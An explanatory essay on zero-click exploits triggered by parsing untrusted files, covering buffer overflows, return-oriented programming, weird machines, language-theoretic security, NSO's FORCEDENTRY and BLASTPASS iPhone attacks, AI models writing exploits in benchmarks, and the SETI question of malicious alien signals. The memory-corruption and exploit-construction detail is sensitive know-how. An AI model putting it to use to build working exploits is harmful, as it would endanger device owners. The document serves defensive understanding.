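# Exploits triggered by parsing untrusted data, and what they imply for alien signals

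## Reading data without running it: the question about alien signals

A parsing exploit is a file or message that takes control of a computer while a program is reading it. The victim does not have to start a program or install anything and, in the worst cases, does not even have to open the message. Such attacks show that information can do harm without being run, contrary to a common assumption. They also bear on an old question in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) about whether a radio message from another civilization could harm the computers that decode it.

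In 2021, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, captured an attack used against a Saudi activist's iPhone. NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells hacking tools to governments, had built it. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security research team Project Zero, worked out how it operated. The attack arrived as a file that looked like a GIF, the format of short looping animations. Apple wanted GIFs to loop endlessly, so its messaging software processed each one on arrival, "well before the message is shown", and that processing was enough to trigger the attack. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to do anything.

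There have been other attacks like this. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes another NSO attack that used an image in a message attachment. In August 2025 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, in *High-Severity Zero-Day Vulnerability in Apple Products* (2025), warned of another flaw in Apple's image software. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, reported that attackers had combined it with a flaw in WhatsApp so that the victim again did not have to click anything. Phones are becoming more exposed as they do more automatically. Google's messaging app now decodes incoming audio attachments to transcribe them. As a result, Google Project Zero (2026) reported, most Android phones decode a stranger's recording before the owner has touched it.

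### Formats, decoders and payloads

A file is a row of numbers whose meaning depends on the file format. In a simple picture format, the first two numbers might give the width and height, and every later number the brightness of one point. A parser is the part of a program that reads incoming data and works out its structure. Here it would find the width, the height and the place where the points begin. A decoder is a program that turns encoded or compressed data into pictures, sound, text or numbers. Every decoder contains a parser, because it has to find the data's structure before it can convert the data.

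Real formats are much more complicated. They allow for compression, color tables, animation and pictures inside documents, and each feature needs code that could contain mistakes. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an input make a program do something its makers ruled out. For example, a decoder for the simple picture format might set aside memory for the number of points implied by the width and height, but then copy in every point the file contains. If the file contains too many, the extra points overwrite whatever is next in memory. An exploit is an input that someone builds to take advantage of a vulnerability, and its payload is the part that specifies what the attacker wants done after gaining control.

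A program's attack surface is all the code that an outsider's data can reach, and it can be far larger than the developers intended. Apple's engineers probably meant only to copy a GIF and change its loop setting. But the image library they used ignored the file extension and guessed the format from the contents, so a file with a .gif extension could reach more than 20 decoders, some of them obscure. Beer and Groß estimated that this exposed hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

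A misplaced number can do so much damage because most computers keep instructions and data in the same kind of memory. Each instruction is a number, written in the binary language of a given type of processor, called its instruction set. In the 1940s designers began to store these numbers in ordinary memory instead of fixing the program in wiring and switches. This lets one machine change jobs quickly and lets one program write or fetch another. Nothing in the numbers themselves marks them as instructions or data. An app being downloaded to a phone is data, just as a photograph is, and it becomes a program when the operating system directs the processor to its first instruction.

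Storing data and programs in separate regions of memory makes an attack harder, but it does not make data harmless. Programmers who dismissed the idea of an alien virus cited this separation, as Turchin reports in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*. On most modern machines, the processor will not normally execute anything in a region that the operating system has marked as data. But the data regions also hold information that determines what the program does next. Leech describes the standard example in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*. When a program breaks off to carry out a subtask, it stores the address at which it should resume close to the subtask's working data. An attacker who can overwrite that address can choose where the program goes.

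### Four ways to handle a signal

Phone owners have little control over how their phones process a picture, but astronomers would have more control over how they process a signal from space. The risk depends on which of four things they do with the signal.

At minimum, the recipients of a signal can record it. A radio receiver measures the incoming wave many times a second and stores the measurements, or samples, as numbers. Its engineers have already fixed how large each number can be and how many the system will store, and the system accepts any sequence of values within those limits. Software may then search the samples for something unnatural. SETI@home, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, spread this work across volunteers' home computers. *SETI@home* (2025) describes how the project's analysts removed probable radio interference and then ranked groups of detections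 that might share a single cosmic source. They were looking for a transmitter, so the software never had to read a message.

Engineers can also decode the signal with existing software. If the wave carries symbols, they can demodulate it, recovering the symbols or bits that the sender encoded. They can then feed the bits to programs written for other purposes, such as decompression tools, image viewers and utilities that guess file types. The iPhone was in this situation in 2021. Any flaws in the decoder are human mistakes that existed before the signal was decoded, and a hostile sender would have to guess them from light-years away.

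A long message might instead explain how to read it, and programmers would then write a new decoder from that explanation. This would give the sender some influence over how the decoder works, which NSO never had over Apple's. In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) argue that decompressing a message of this kind would mean executing alien code.

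Finally, people can deliberately run a program that the sender supplied. Most of the fiction describes this case. Turchin traces the idea to Fred Hoyle's *A for Andromeda*, in which astronomers receive the plans for a computer and a program to run on it, and to the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*. The sender in these stories doesn't need an exploit, because the humans hand over control themselves. Whether to trust a stranger's software is a separate question from whether reading a message can be dangerous, and the two should be treated separately.

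The boundaries are not perfectly sharp, because a description of a decoder can become so elaborate that following it amounts to running a program. Astronomers also might not know at first what they had. Garrett (2026), in *Beyond the Beacon*, points out that the information in a signal might emerge gradually, first as structure, then as a stream of symbols and only later as content. Garrett cites A Sign in Space, an exercise in which organizers transmitted a simulated alien message and invited the public to decode it. Thousands of people took part and extracted the signal within days, but decoding the image inside it, a diagram of amino acids, took another year. Copies of a real signal could easily sit on thousands of ordinary computers for that long while their owners tried one existing tool after another on bits that nobody understood.

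### Carrigan's "SETI hacker"

Richard Carrigan, a particle physicist at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory in Illinois, brought the question into the scientific literature with *The Ultimate Hacker*, which he presented at a bioastronomy conference in 2002 and published in the proceedings in 2004. Space agencies already treated biological contamination as a remote but real possibility, and Carrigan suggested that signals might also contain something harmful. He acknowledged the obvious objection that the peculiarities of human computer logic and code "constitute an impenetrable firewall" against anything written elsewhere. He proposed ways to examine that objection, and ways to decontaminate signals in case it was wrong.

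A longer article followed in *Acta Astronautica* in 2006. It described two dangers, in a passage that the computer scientist Martyn Amos quoted (Amos (2005), in *Little green hackers*). One was a virus in the message "that takes over the computer at the receiver". The other was an open message that supplied impenetrable software, or instructions for building a hardware translator. Carrigan warned that either could do its damage before anyone noticed an attack. A virus has to defeat software that humans wrote without reference to the sender, whereas the second danger depends on people following the sender's instructions.

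Carrigan's case rested largely on the size of the message. Carrigan told Space.com that a beacon with less than 100 kilobytes of content, repeating every ten seconds or so, would need few precautions (David (2003), in *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*). A large message would need more. It would almost certainly be compressed, and the sender would have to include the method of decompression. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) gives some of the journal article's estimates: about 1 gigabyte for a desktop operating system, 1 to 10 gigabytes for an education through graduate school, and 25 exabytes (25 billion gigabytes) for all the world's information together with a profile of every inhabitant. Leech puts the interstellar channel that Carrigan assumed at roughly 100 kilobits per second. At that rate a gigabyte takes about 22 hours to arrive, and no one could check it by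 eye. Carrigan concluded that a message could easily be too large for its intent to be apparent.

This is a sound argument for caution with large messages, because a hidden program is harder to find in them. But it gives little support to the idea of a virus, because it does not explain how the program would come to run on a machine its author had never seen. Turchin, who thinks the danger from alien messages is serious, reports that Carrigan never gave up on direct infection, but Turchin himself calls it implausible.

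Press coverage focused on the possibility of an alien virus. In November 2005 the *Guardian* reported Carrigan's worry that SETI researchers were putting the world's computers at risk by distributing signals to volunteers over the internet, and the proposal that they build a quarantine into their network (Sample (2005), in *Scientists, be on guard ... ET might be a malicious hacker*). The security trade press ran headlines such as SC Media's *ET could hack internet*. SETI@home was a poor example, because few ways of handling a signal give a sender less to exploit. Its volunteers were only measuring samples, which Berkeley had put into files of its own design.

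Security specialists were mostly amused. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, imagined aliens 25 light-years away who took offense at early television and struck back at once. They would have had to send their attack in 1980 and predict the computers that would receive it. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the idea the "most bizarre movie-plot threat to date" (Schneier (2005), in *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*), using his term for a danger that grips people because it is vivid rather than likely. Leech, a former security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force, estimated the odds of a blind attack and found them hopeless. The SETI League announced this result to the press in *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005). The astronomer Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute had already told Space.com that radio searches average the signal over seconds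 or minutes, which wipes out any message in it.

When Hippke and Learned revived the question, Schneier (2018), in *Malware from Space*, replied in one sentence that enslavement by malicious AIs was more likely. But Garrett, vice-chair of the International Academy of Astronautics' SETI committee, told Cooper (2026), in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, that the concern is legitimate. Garrett thinks the risk depends on the signal's content, since a plain carrier wave is inert but machine-readable content might lead people to execute instructions they do not understand. Garrett also expects that in most realistic cases the raw data, or the means of obtaining them, would be widely available before anyone had worked out what they contained. If so, Carrigan's quarantine would be very hard to enforce.

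### Two intuitions

People joked about the question, but they also disagreed about what data can do. One side held that data is inert. Amos argued this most clearly, saying that a virus can take over a computer only if it is in the machine's native language or some other executable form and the computer then executes it. Even a signal containing a working virus would be safe, Amos wrote, because "we would still have to then knowingly run it". The iPhone attack shows that this last step is wrong, since the activist did not knowingly run anything. The file did not need to contain a program in the phone's native language either, because the attackers performed their first computations with the drawing commands of an image format. But part of Amos's objection still holds, because the file had to match the particular program that would read it in great detail.

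The opposite intuition is that any input can be an attack. Many security engineers would accept Turchin's reason for it, that one hole is enough to prove a system vulnerable, while proving it safe means closing every hole. Taken literally, the claim is too strong because, as Leech notes, nobody can attack a properly constructed program through its data. It is better read as a warning that programmers rarely manage to construct one. The claim also ignores the attacker's need to study the target. NSO could buy as many iPhones as it liked, and the faulty code came from Xpdf, whose source anyone can download. Attackers who cannot study a program in advance can sometimes probe it and watch how it responds, but a sender hundreds of light-years away can do neither.

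In a 2006 comment on Centauri Dreams, a reader concluded from this that if astronomers found a signal that worked as a computer virus, it would be strong evidence that the signal had not come from another world. The inference looks right for software that people had already written when the signal arrived. It is weaker for a decoder that people write afterwards from the sender's description, because the sender would then know a good deal about at least one program on Earth.

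## How a malformed input takes control of the program reading it

Many attacks on decoders start with a wrong length. The harm occurs when the program uses that length and writes data in the wrong place.

### A worked overflow

Suppose a picture format stores a color table followed by the pixels, and every file begins with the sizes of these two parts. In one file the sizes are 200 bytes and 100 bytes, where a byte is a number from 0 to 255. The decoder adds the sizes to work out how much memory it needs, but its programmer allowed only 8 bits for the total. An 8-bit counter starts again at 0 after reaching 255, so the true total of 300 is stored as 300 − 256 = 44.

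The decoder reserves 44 bytes. It then copies in the 200 bytes of the color table and the 100 bytes of points, using the original sizes, which are both correct. The first 44 bytes fill the reserved space, or buffer, and the other 256 go into whatever memory comes next. Some programming languages would stop the copy at the end of the buffer. C and C++, still used for most operating systems and browsers, leave that check to the programmer.

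The damage depends on what is next to the buffer. The address that a program stores beside a subtask's working data, so that it can resume afterwards, is called the return address, and the region that holds both is the stack. A simplified stack for this decoder might look like this:

| Bytes of picture data | What the program keeps there | Effect of overwriting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–44 | The buffer | None, since the data belong here |
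| 45–52 | The number of rows still to draw | The program draws too many rows or too few |
| 53–60 | The address where the finished picture should go | The program writes its next output to an address taken from the file |
| 61–68 | The return address | The program continues from an address taken from the file |
| 69–300 | Working data of the tasks that called the decoder | Errors later on, if the program gets that far |

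The attacker wrote the file and so chose all 300 bytes, including the eight that replace the return address. When the subtask ends, the processor loads those eight bytes as an address and continues from there. It cannot distinguish them from the address the program originally stored.

Buffers can also be in the heap, a region for data that a program creates as it runs. The heap normally contains no return addresses, but it often contains function pointers, the stored addresses of functions that the program will call later. A decoder might keep one for each compression method it supports. Overwriting a function pointer also redirects the program, but only when the program next uses the pointer to make a call.

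*SoK*, a 2013 survey of memory corruption by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, divides attacks like this into six steps: (1) a pointer, or stored memory address, moves outside the data it belongs to; (2) the program writes to that address; (3) the write changes a return address or function pointer; (4) the new value is the address of code useful to the attacker; (5) the program loads that address; and (6) it runs the code there. In the toy decoder, the copying loop performs the first two steps as soon as it passes byte 44.

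The fourth step requires the attacker to know something about the target. The attack fails unless the corrupted return address contains a real location, and address randomization is meant to keep the attacker from supplying one. Attackers often get around this with an information leak, such as a flaw that makes the program read past the end of a buffer and include that data in its output. A leak only helps an attacker who can see the output.

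Some attacks never redirect the program. Szekeres and colleagues give the example of a program that records in a single variable whether the current user is an administrator. An overflow that changes the variable from false to true gives the attacker an administrator's powers, while the program still follows the path its programmers wrote. Attackers can also exploit errors that don't involve a wrong length. A program may release a piece of memory and then keep using its old address after other data has been stored there. If that data came from the attacker, the program will treat it as whatever used to be there.

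### Why most malformed files only cause a crash

If the 256 extra bytes were random, the toy decoder would almost certainly crash. A return address on a modern computer is 8 bytes long, so it has 2⁶⁴ possible values. If the program occupies one gigabyte of memory, a random value has about one chance in 17 billion of pointing inside it. For nearly all other values, the processor reports an error and the operating system shuts the program down. Even a value that points inside the program will probably lead to data that the processor will not execute, or into the middle of an unrelated task.

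Many defenses turn a possible takeover into a crash. For example, a compiler can place a secret number, known as a stack cookie, just before each return address, and add code that checks the number before the subtask ends. An overflow that writes straight through the stack to the return address also changes the cookie, so the check fails and the program stops itself. The attacker fails to take control but still shuts the program down.

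Other flaws give an attacker too little control to do more than crash the program. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that an Anthropic model found in FFmpeg, a widely used library for decoding video. The decoder divides each frame into slices and keeps a table showing which slice each part of the frame belongs to. The table stores 16-bit numbers, with 65,535 meaning "no slice", but the counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit. In a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice gets the number 65,535, so the decoder mistakes an empty position for a real neighbor and writes a few bytes outside its memory. This crashes the program, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to do more with those few bytes. The flaw had survived 16 years of testing, including tests with millions of randomly generated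 videos that failed to cause even a crash.

Many crashes involve no misplaced write. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models find bugs, contains 45 memory-safety bugs. Of these, 23 are reads outside a buffer, which may leak information but don't overwrite anything. Only five are listed as out-of-bounds writes and three as stack buffer overflows. Another 32 bugs in the benchmark are denial-of-service and other faults, such as requests for far too much memory.

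Carlini and colleagues measured how much rarer full control is than a crash. In April 2026 they reported running Claude Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grading the worst crash it produced on a five-tier scale. The model caused 595 crashes in the two mildest tiers and a handful in the next two, and it took full control of ten targets.

The share of bugs that get turned into working exploits depends on the attacker as well as on the bugs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that gave models 898 known vulnerabilities, each with an input that already triggered the flaw. With two hours per task and some defenses switched off, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits through the intended flaw for 15 of them, and Mythos Preview did so for 157. Both models had the same bugs,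 so at least 142 of the ones Opus 4.6 failed to exploit were exploitable. A crash that nobody has yet turned into an exploit may therefore still be exploitable by a more skilled attacker.

The models had advantages that many attackers lack. They had the source code and the compiled program, and could try an idea, see how it failed and try again. Some of the targets were browser engines, which run JavaScript programs from strangers. An attacker can use such a program to examine memory and calculate addresses during the attack. This may partly explain the high success rate on known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports success in 181 of 250 trials. An attack through a picture file usually has to work without a scripting language, and often on the first attempt.

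### From injected instructions to borrowed code

In the earliest attacks, the input contained the instructions the attacker wanted to run. The Morris worm used a buffer overflow to spread across the internet in 1988, and Aleph One's "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit" (1996) is the classic explanation of the technique. The attacker fills the buffer with instructions for the target's processor and replaces the return address with the buffer's address, so the processor runs those instructions when the subtask ends. To do this, the attacker must know the processor's instruction set and the buffer's location.

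*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) points out that readers who concentrated on the injected instructions could overlook how much the victim's own code contributed to the attack. The program's copying loop overwrote the return address, and its own return instruction made the jump. In 1997 another hacker, Solar Designer, took this further and injected no instructions at all. The standard C library, which was already in the target's memory, contained code for starting other programs. The attacker only had to arrange data on the stack in the layout this code required and then direct the processor to the code.

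Attackers can reuse code already in the program to get around the rule that the processor must not execute anything in a data region. Microsoft brought that rule to Windows XP and added address randomization in Windows Vista in 2006, according to Trail of Bits' *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird*. By then attackers had been reusing code for years. In 2000 Tim Newsham showed how to chain several library functions together, and less than half a year later Gerardo Richarte extended the method to fragments from anywhere in the program. Each fragment ends in a return instruction, which takes the next address from the stack. If the attacker controls the stack, a list of addresses there works as a program, with the fragments as its instructions. Security researchers now call this return-oriented programming.

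An attacker who reuses the target's own code doesn't have to deliver instructions, but must know much more about the target. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert's *SoK*, a newer survey of memory attacks and defenses, distinguishes four kinds of knowledge: where the code is, what instructions it contains, where the data are and what the data mean. An attacker who changes a function pointer may need to know both where the pointer is and which address to put there. One who chains code fragments also needs to know the exact instructions in the target's copy of the program. Two programs that do the same job, or even two versions of one program, can differ in all four.

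Attackers can also compute with the operations a program normally performs on its data. Bratus and colleagues describe a common memory manager that kept a list of free blocks and stored the list's links between the blocks. An overflow could alter those links. When the manager later updated the list, it would copy a value chosen by the attacker to an address chosen by the attacker. Attackers could use the standard C function for formatting text in a similar way, because one of its obscure features writes the length of the output so far to an address in memory.

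Bratus and colleagues call these "weird instructions", and together they make up a weird machine, an unintended computer that the attacker programs through inputs. According to *What are Weird Machines?*, a bibliography hosted by Dartmouth College, the term comes from a 2009 talk. FORCEDENTRY, the 2021 iPhone attack, contained a particularly elaborate weird machine built from an image format's drawing operations.

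Attackers can exploit ordinary code this way because it accepts more than its programmers intended. Trail of Bits gives the example of a short function that adds an item to a list. The programmer meant it to work only on list items, but once compiled it will work on any eight bytes of memory. An attacker who controls the relevant pointer can use the function to check whether a location is empty, and then to read or fill it.

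### Dullien's theory of weird machines

Exploit writers understood most of this from experience, but they had no agreed definition of an exploit. Thomas Dullien, a security researcher also known as Halvar Flake, gave one in 2017 in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. He starts from the machine the programmer wanted to build, which he calls the intended finite-state machine and which is free of bugs by definition. A finite-state machine consists of a finite set of states Q, a starting state i, a set of final states F, an input alphabet Σ, an output alphabet Δ, a transition function δ: Q × Σ → Q that gives the next state for each state and input, and an output function σ: Q × Σ → Δ that gives the output. Any program on a real computer fits this description, since real computers have finite memory.

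Programmers don't have the intended machine itself, so they write a program that makes a general-purpose computer emulate it. The computer can be in vastly more states than the intended machine, and Dullien divides the computer's states into three groups. Each sane state represents a state of the intended machine. Transitory states occur on the way from one sane state to another, and always lead to the intended one whatever further input arrives. All other states are weird states. The toy decoder enters a weird state when it reserves 44 bytes for a 300-byte picture, because the decoder its programmer had in mind has no corresponding state.

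The program generally can't detect that it is in a weird state, so it keeps applying operations meant for sane states. Each operation usually leads to another weird state, and the attacker's inputs determine which operations come next. The inputs therefore act as a program that runs on the target's code and memory. Dullien defines exploitation as choosing a suitable sane state, moving the computer from there into a weird state, and then programming the weird machine to violate a security property. A security property is a statement about the intended machine's behavior that should hold for any input.

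Dullien illustrates this with a small machine that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under its own 32-bit password. When someone submits a stored password, the machine returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. The machine is secure if an attacker can't do better than guessing, which means that after n attempts, the chance of having obtained someone else's secret is at most n/2³². Dullien then wrote two programs that emulate this machine and considered an attacker who can flip a single bit, once, anywhere in memory except in a few protected cells.

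One program stores its entries in a linked list. Each entry holds a password, a secret and the address of the next entry. The attacker stores and retrieves entries until one of their own sits directly before the victim's in memory, then flips a bit so that the address pointing to the attacker's entry is too high by one. The program now reads that entry starting one cell too far along, so it treats the attacker's secret as the password, the address after it as the secret, and the victim's password as the address of the next entry. When the attacker submits their own secret as the password, the program deletes the misread entry and, in doing so, overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker then submits that number and receives the victim's secret.

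The other program keeps its pairs in a plain array and searches it from start to finish every time. Dullien proves that flipping a bit in this program gains the attacker almost nothing. If the bit belongs to an entry that the attacker stored, the attacker could have made the same change by retrieving the entry and storing a new one. If it belongs to the victim's password, the flip replaces one unknown number with another. The few reachable weird states, such as two entries with the same password, produce no output that the attacker couldn't have obtained otherwise. An attacker who can't flip a bit can achieve everything that one who can does, using at most 10,000 extra steps. With 2³² possible passwords, that many steps give a chance of about one in 430,000 of guessing the right one.

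Proving that a program is unexploitable therefore requires a precise description of the intended machine, a stated security property and limit on what the attacker can corrupt, and an argument that covers every weird state within the attacker's reach. *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (Dullien, 2016) distinguishes this from proving that a program is correct. A correct program has no bug that leads into a weird state, although a hardware fault could still put it in one. An unexploitable program may enter weird states, as long as those the attacker can reach do no harm.

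The proof covers a 45-line program on an imaginary computer and one bit of damage. The toy decoder's overflow changes up to 2,048 bits, and real decoders contain many addresses that refer to other addresses, the feature that made the linked list vulnerable. The processor followed the program's own instructions throughout the attack on the linked list, so defenses that only prevent an attacker from redirecting a program can't stop every exploit.

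Dullien also claims more broadly that, with enough time to prepare an exploit, "non-exploitability is the exception, not the rule". This is an expert's generalization from cases, and the paper doesn't prove it. It cites flaws in the Sendmail mail program, the Apache web server and memory chips that many specialists had thought useless to attackers until someone exploited them. Such a list can't show how often the specialists were right, since a flaw that really is useless attracts little attention. But newer evidence supports the view that people underestimate attackers. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build one of the 2026 benchmarks, and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had discussed a plan for exploiting a particular browser flaw and dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview carried out the same plan without any public description to follow.

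### Parsers as recognizers of a language

Dullien's theory describes what happens once a program has reached a weird state. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is an attempt to explain why parsers so often let programs reach one. Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed it from the theory of formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings of symbols, and a recognizer is a machine that accepts the strings in the set and rejects all others. The valid files of a format form a language, and a parser acts as a recognizer for it. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argue in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* that programmers write most of these recognizers by hand, without a clear definition of the language, so the recognizers accept inputs that the rest of the program can't handle.

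Some languages need more powerful recognizers than others. A machine with a fixed amount of memory is enough for regular languages, such as a format whose fields all have fixed lengths. Context-free languages, which can have brackets nested to any depth, require a stack to track which brackets are still open. Context-sensitive languages require still more powerful recognizers, with working memory that grows with the input, and some languages require the full power of a general computer. A recognizer that is too weak for its language will make mistakes. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) examined filters meant to stop attacks on databases. Several used machines with fixed memory, although the queries they checked could contain nested parentheses.

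Sassaman and colleagues count every format with a length field as at least context-sensitive, because a number in one part of the input determines the structure of another part. Strictly, this is true only if the length has no upper limit. An 8-bit length field allows just 256 cases, and a machine with fixed memory could handle each one separately. Length fields are still a common source of errors, because the program has to do arithmetic with a number supplied by an untrusted sender.

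For the most powerful languages, no recognizer can be complete. If a file can contain a program, and is valid only if that program eventually stops, then checking the file means solving the halting problem, which mathematicians have proved no method can do for every program. Some common formats can contain programs; PDF files, for example, can include JavaScript. Bratus and colleagues recall that experts used to laugh at the "Good Times" hoax, which warned that merely reading a certain email could damage a computer. The experts were right as long as email was plain text. A few years later, email programs began to accept web pages and active code, and experts were soon telling people not to open messages from strangers.

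The halting theorem is proven, but it applies only loosely to security. It concerns machines with unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has a finite number of states that one could in principle check one by one. In practice there are too many to check, since a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. The theorem also rules out only a method that works for every input. A cautious checker could reject all files that contain programs, although it would wrongly reject some harmless ones. Sassaman and colleagues argue that a system can't in practice be secure unless its inputs are simple to parse. They support this with telling examples, but they don't measure how often simple and complex formats lead to exploits.

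Programs can mishandle simple formats too. The toy picture file is valid because its format allows sizes of 200 and 100, so an ideal recognizer would accept it. The error occurs afterwards, when the decoder uses the two numbers. Sassaman and colleagues concede that a correct parser "lacks the magical power to make the system unexploitable", though they expect it to leave an attacker far less to exploit. They therefore recommend simple input languages, an idea that now influences the design of safer parsers.

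LangSec also explains a kind of attack that does not corrupt memory. Two programs may read the same data differently, and an attacker can exploit the difference. Web browsers rely on certificates, in which an authority vouches for a website's identity. Sassaman and colleagues describe an attacker who owns badguy.com and requests a certificate for a name made up of "www.paypal.com", a zero byte and ".badguy.com". The authority's software reads the whole name, identifies it as part of badguy.com and signs the certificate. Some browsers treated the zero byte as the end of the name, so they accepted the certificate as PayPal's.

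A general method exists for checking whether two parsers agree when the languages they read are regular or deterministic context-free, meaning that a parser can read them without ever having to guess between alternatives. Mathematicians have proved that no such method exists for context-free languages as a whole, or for anything more powerful. Engineers can still prove that two particular parsers agree, or look for inputs on which they differ, which is how Patterson, Sassaman and the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found many of the certificate flaws.

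A safety check on a message from space would face the same difficulty. A scanner could parse the message as only a picture and some text and approve it, while the decoder behind it divided the same bits differently and extracted something else. Carrigan's proposal to decontaminate signals would therefore require the scanner and every decoder to parse the message the same way.

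## Three phone attacks that worked before the message was opened

Apple's messaging software had a mismatch of this kind in 2021. It accepted a file as a GIF because of its name, but its image library then parsed the file as a PDF. NSO used this mismatch in FORCEDENTRY, the attack on the Saudi activist, and a similar one two years later in BLASTPASS. Google's Project Zero has since built an attack on Google's Pixel phones to find out how hard it would be.

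Detailed published accounts of all three attacks show what each attacker had to know about the phone in advance. The hardest thing to know was usually where anything was in memory, because address randomization places programs at unpredictable addresses. Each attack dealt with this differently.

### FORCEDENTRY

NSO needed only a phone number or an Apple username to deliver FORCEDENTRY. Apple had built a sandbox for incoming messages called BlastDoor, a restricted environment meant to limit the damage if an attacker takes over the program inside it. But the step that made GIFs loop ran outside BlastDoor, in a process with weaker restrictions.

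The PDF contained a picture in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s that office scanners used for black-and-white pages. A JBIG2 encoder finds shapes that recur on a page, such as the letter e, and stores one copy of each with a list of the places where the decoder should draw it. This makes files small, but poorly designed encoders sometimes swapped similar characters, which changed the figures on scanned invoices. To avoid such errors, a file can also store the difference between the shared copy and each original. The decoder then corrects the copy by applying logical operations to its pixels. A JBIG2 file is therefore a list of drawing commands, which the decoder carries out once, in order.

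Apple's decoder failed when calculating a sum, as the toy decoder did. Before drawing a block of text, it added up the number of shapes in each collection the text used, to work out how much memory it needed to list them all. It kept the total in 32 bits, which limited it to about 4.3 billion. NSO's file pushed the total past that limit, so the decoder reserved a small buffer and began to write a very long list into it.

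The decoder would have written more than 32 gigabytes and crashed, but Beer and Groß found that NSO had prevented this by controlling what came after the buffer in memory. The first misplaced entries overwrote the directory of the file's parts, which the decoder used to find the next collection of shapes. The decoder could no longer find any such collection, so it stopped adding to the list. By then it had also overwritten part of the record describing the current page, which made the page's height a very large, partly random number.

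The decoder used that height to check whether a drawing command stayed on the page. It now accepted commands that drew far beyond the page into other parts of memory, so NSO could read or change data at any distance it chose from the page. But the distances to the most useful data varied with address randomization, so the exploit had to calculate them during the attack. JBIG2 has no scripting language like a browser's JavaScript, so NSO used the drawing commands to do the arithmetic.

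### How drawing commands became a computer

JBIG2's corrections combine two sets of pixels with the operations AND, OR, XOR and XNOR. In a black-and-white picture each pixel is a single bit, 0 or 1. AND gives 1 only if both bits are 1, and XOR gives 1 only if they differ. XOR with 1 therefore reverses a bit, and applying it to the result of an AND gives an operation called NAND:

| A | B | A AND B | (A AND B) XOR 1, or A NAND B |
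|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Engineers can build every other logical operation from NAND. NOT A is A NAND A, A AND B is NOT (A NAND B), and A OR B is (NOT A) NAND (NOT B). These three operations can compute any function of a fixed number of bits, because a table can list the function's output for every possible input. For each row whose output is 1, NOT and AND can form a test that gives 1 for that row's input and 0 for all others. Joining these tests with OR reproduces the whole table.

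Addition is one such function. Each binary place has two digits, a and b, and a carry c from the previous place. The sum's digit is a XOR b XOR c, and the new carry is (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b)). If a XOR b is computed only once, this takes five operations per place, or 320 for two 64-bit numbers, which helps explain why the file contained more than 70,000 drawing commands. Beer and Groß found that these commands defined a small computer with registers (places to hold a number temporarily), a 64-bit adder and a circuit for comparing numbers.

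An adder is useful against address randomization because the operating system usually moves a whole library of code together, so the distances within it stay the same. Suppose the phone's memory contains the address of a function, and the attacker knows from studying the library that the code they want begins 210 bytes after that address. If the stored address is 7,340 on one phone and 9,340 on another, the same commands give 7,550 on the first and 9,550 on the second. NSO did not have to know either address when it built the file, because the file's logic circuits searched the phone's memory and did the arithmetic there.

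Beer and Groß describe this machine as computationally equivalent to JavaScript. That is a little too strong if the decoder makes only one pass through the commands, because a fixed list that runs once can't repeat a calculation indefinitely. The difference doesn't matter for calculating addresses.

### What FORCEDENTRY did next

According to Beer and Groß's account of the attack's later stages, NSO used this machine only to build a counterfeit object in memory. When Apple's software disposed of the object, it evaluated an expression hidden in the file. The expression was in a language that Apple's programmers use for tasks such as picking names that begin with "t" from a list. Since about 2007 the language had also allowed calls to almost any function in Apple's software, so NSO could write the rest of the attack in it without injecting processor instructions or chaining fragments of code.

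The expression first deleted the fake GIF to hide the attack. It then escaped the sandbox by sending a second expression to the process that handles the phone's mobile service. Apple had tried to stop programs from evaluating expressions from another process, but NSO found a type of object that switched this protection off as it loaded. The second expression sent the phone's model and software build to NSO's server, downloaded the next stage of the attack, and ran it.

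Beer and Groß emphasize that the escape involved no memory corruption and did not depend on a particular version of the operating system. The opening stage was much more specific, because NSO had to know which image formats Apple's software would accept, how the JBIG2 decoder arranged its records and where the memory manager would put them. This stage also relied on iPhones storing the low-order bytes of a number first and on their usual range of memory addresses. Apple fixed the flaw in September 2021 and soon moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor.

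### BLASTPASS

In September 2023 Citizen Lab reported another NSO attack, on an employee of a civil society organization based in Washington, DC. The phone was running iOS 16.6, then the latest version. NSO sent a pass for Apple Wallet, the app that stores tickets and boarding cards. The pass contained two pictures with names ending in ".png", but one was a WebP file and the other a TIFF.

The vulnerability was in the WebP decoder. WebP saves space by giving common values short codes and rare values long ones. The file lists the code lengths, and the decoder uses them to build lookup tables. The decoder reserved enough memory for any valid set of lengths, but checked whether a set was valid only after building the tables. An invalid set could make the last table run past the end of the reserved memory.

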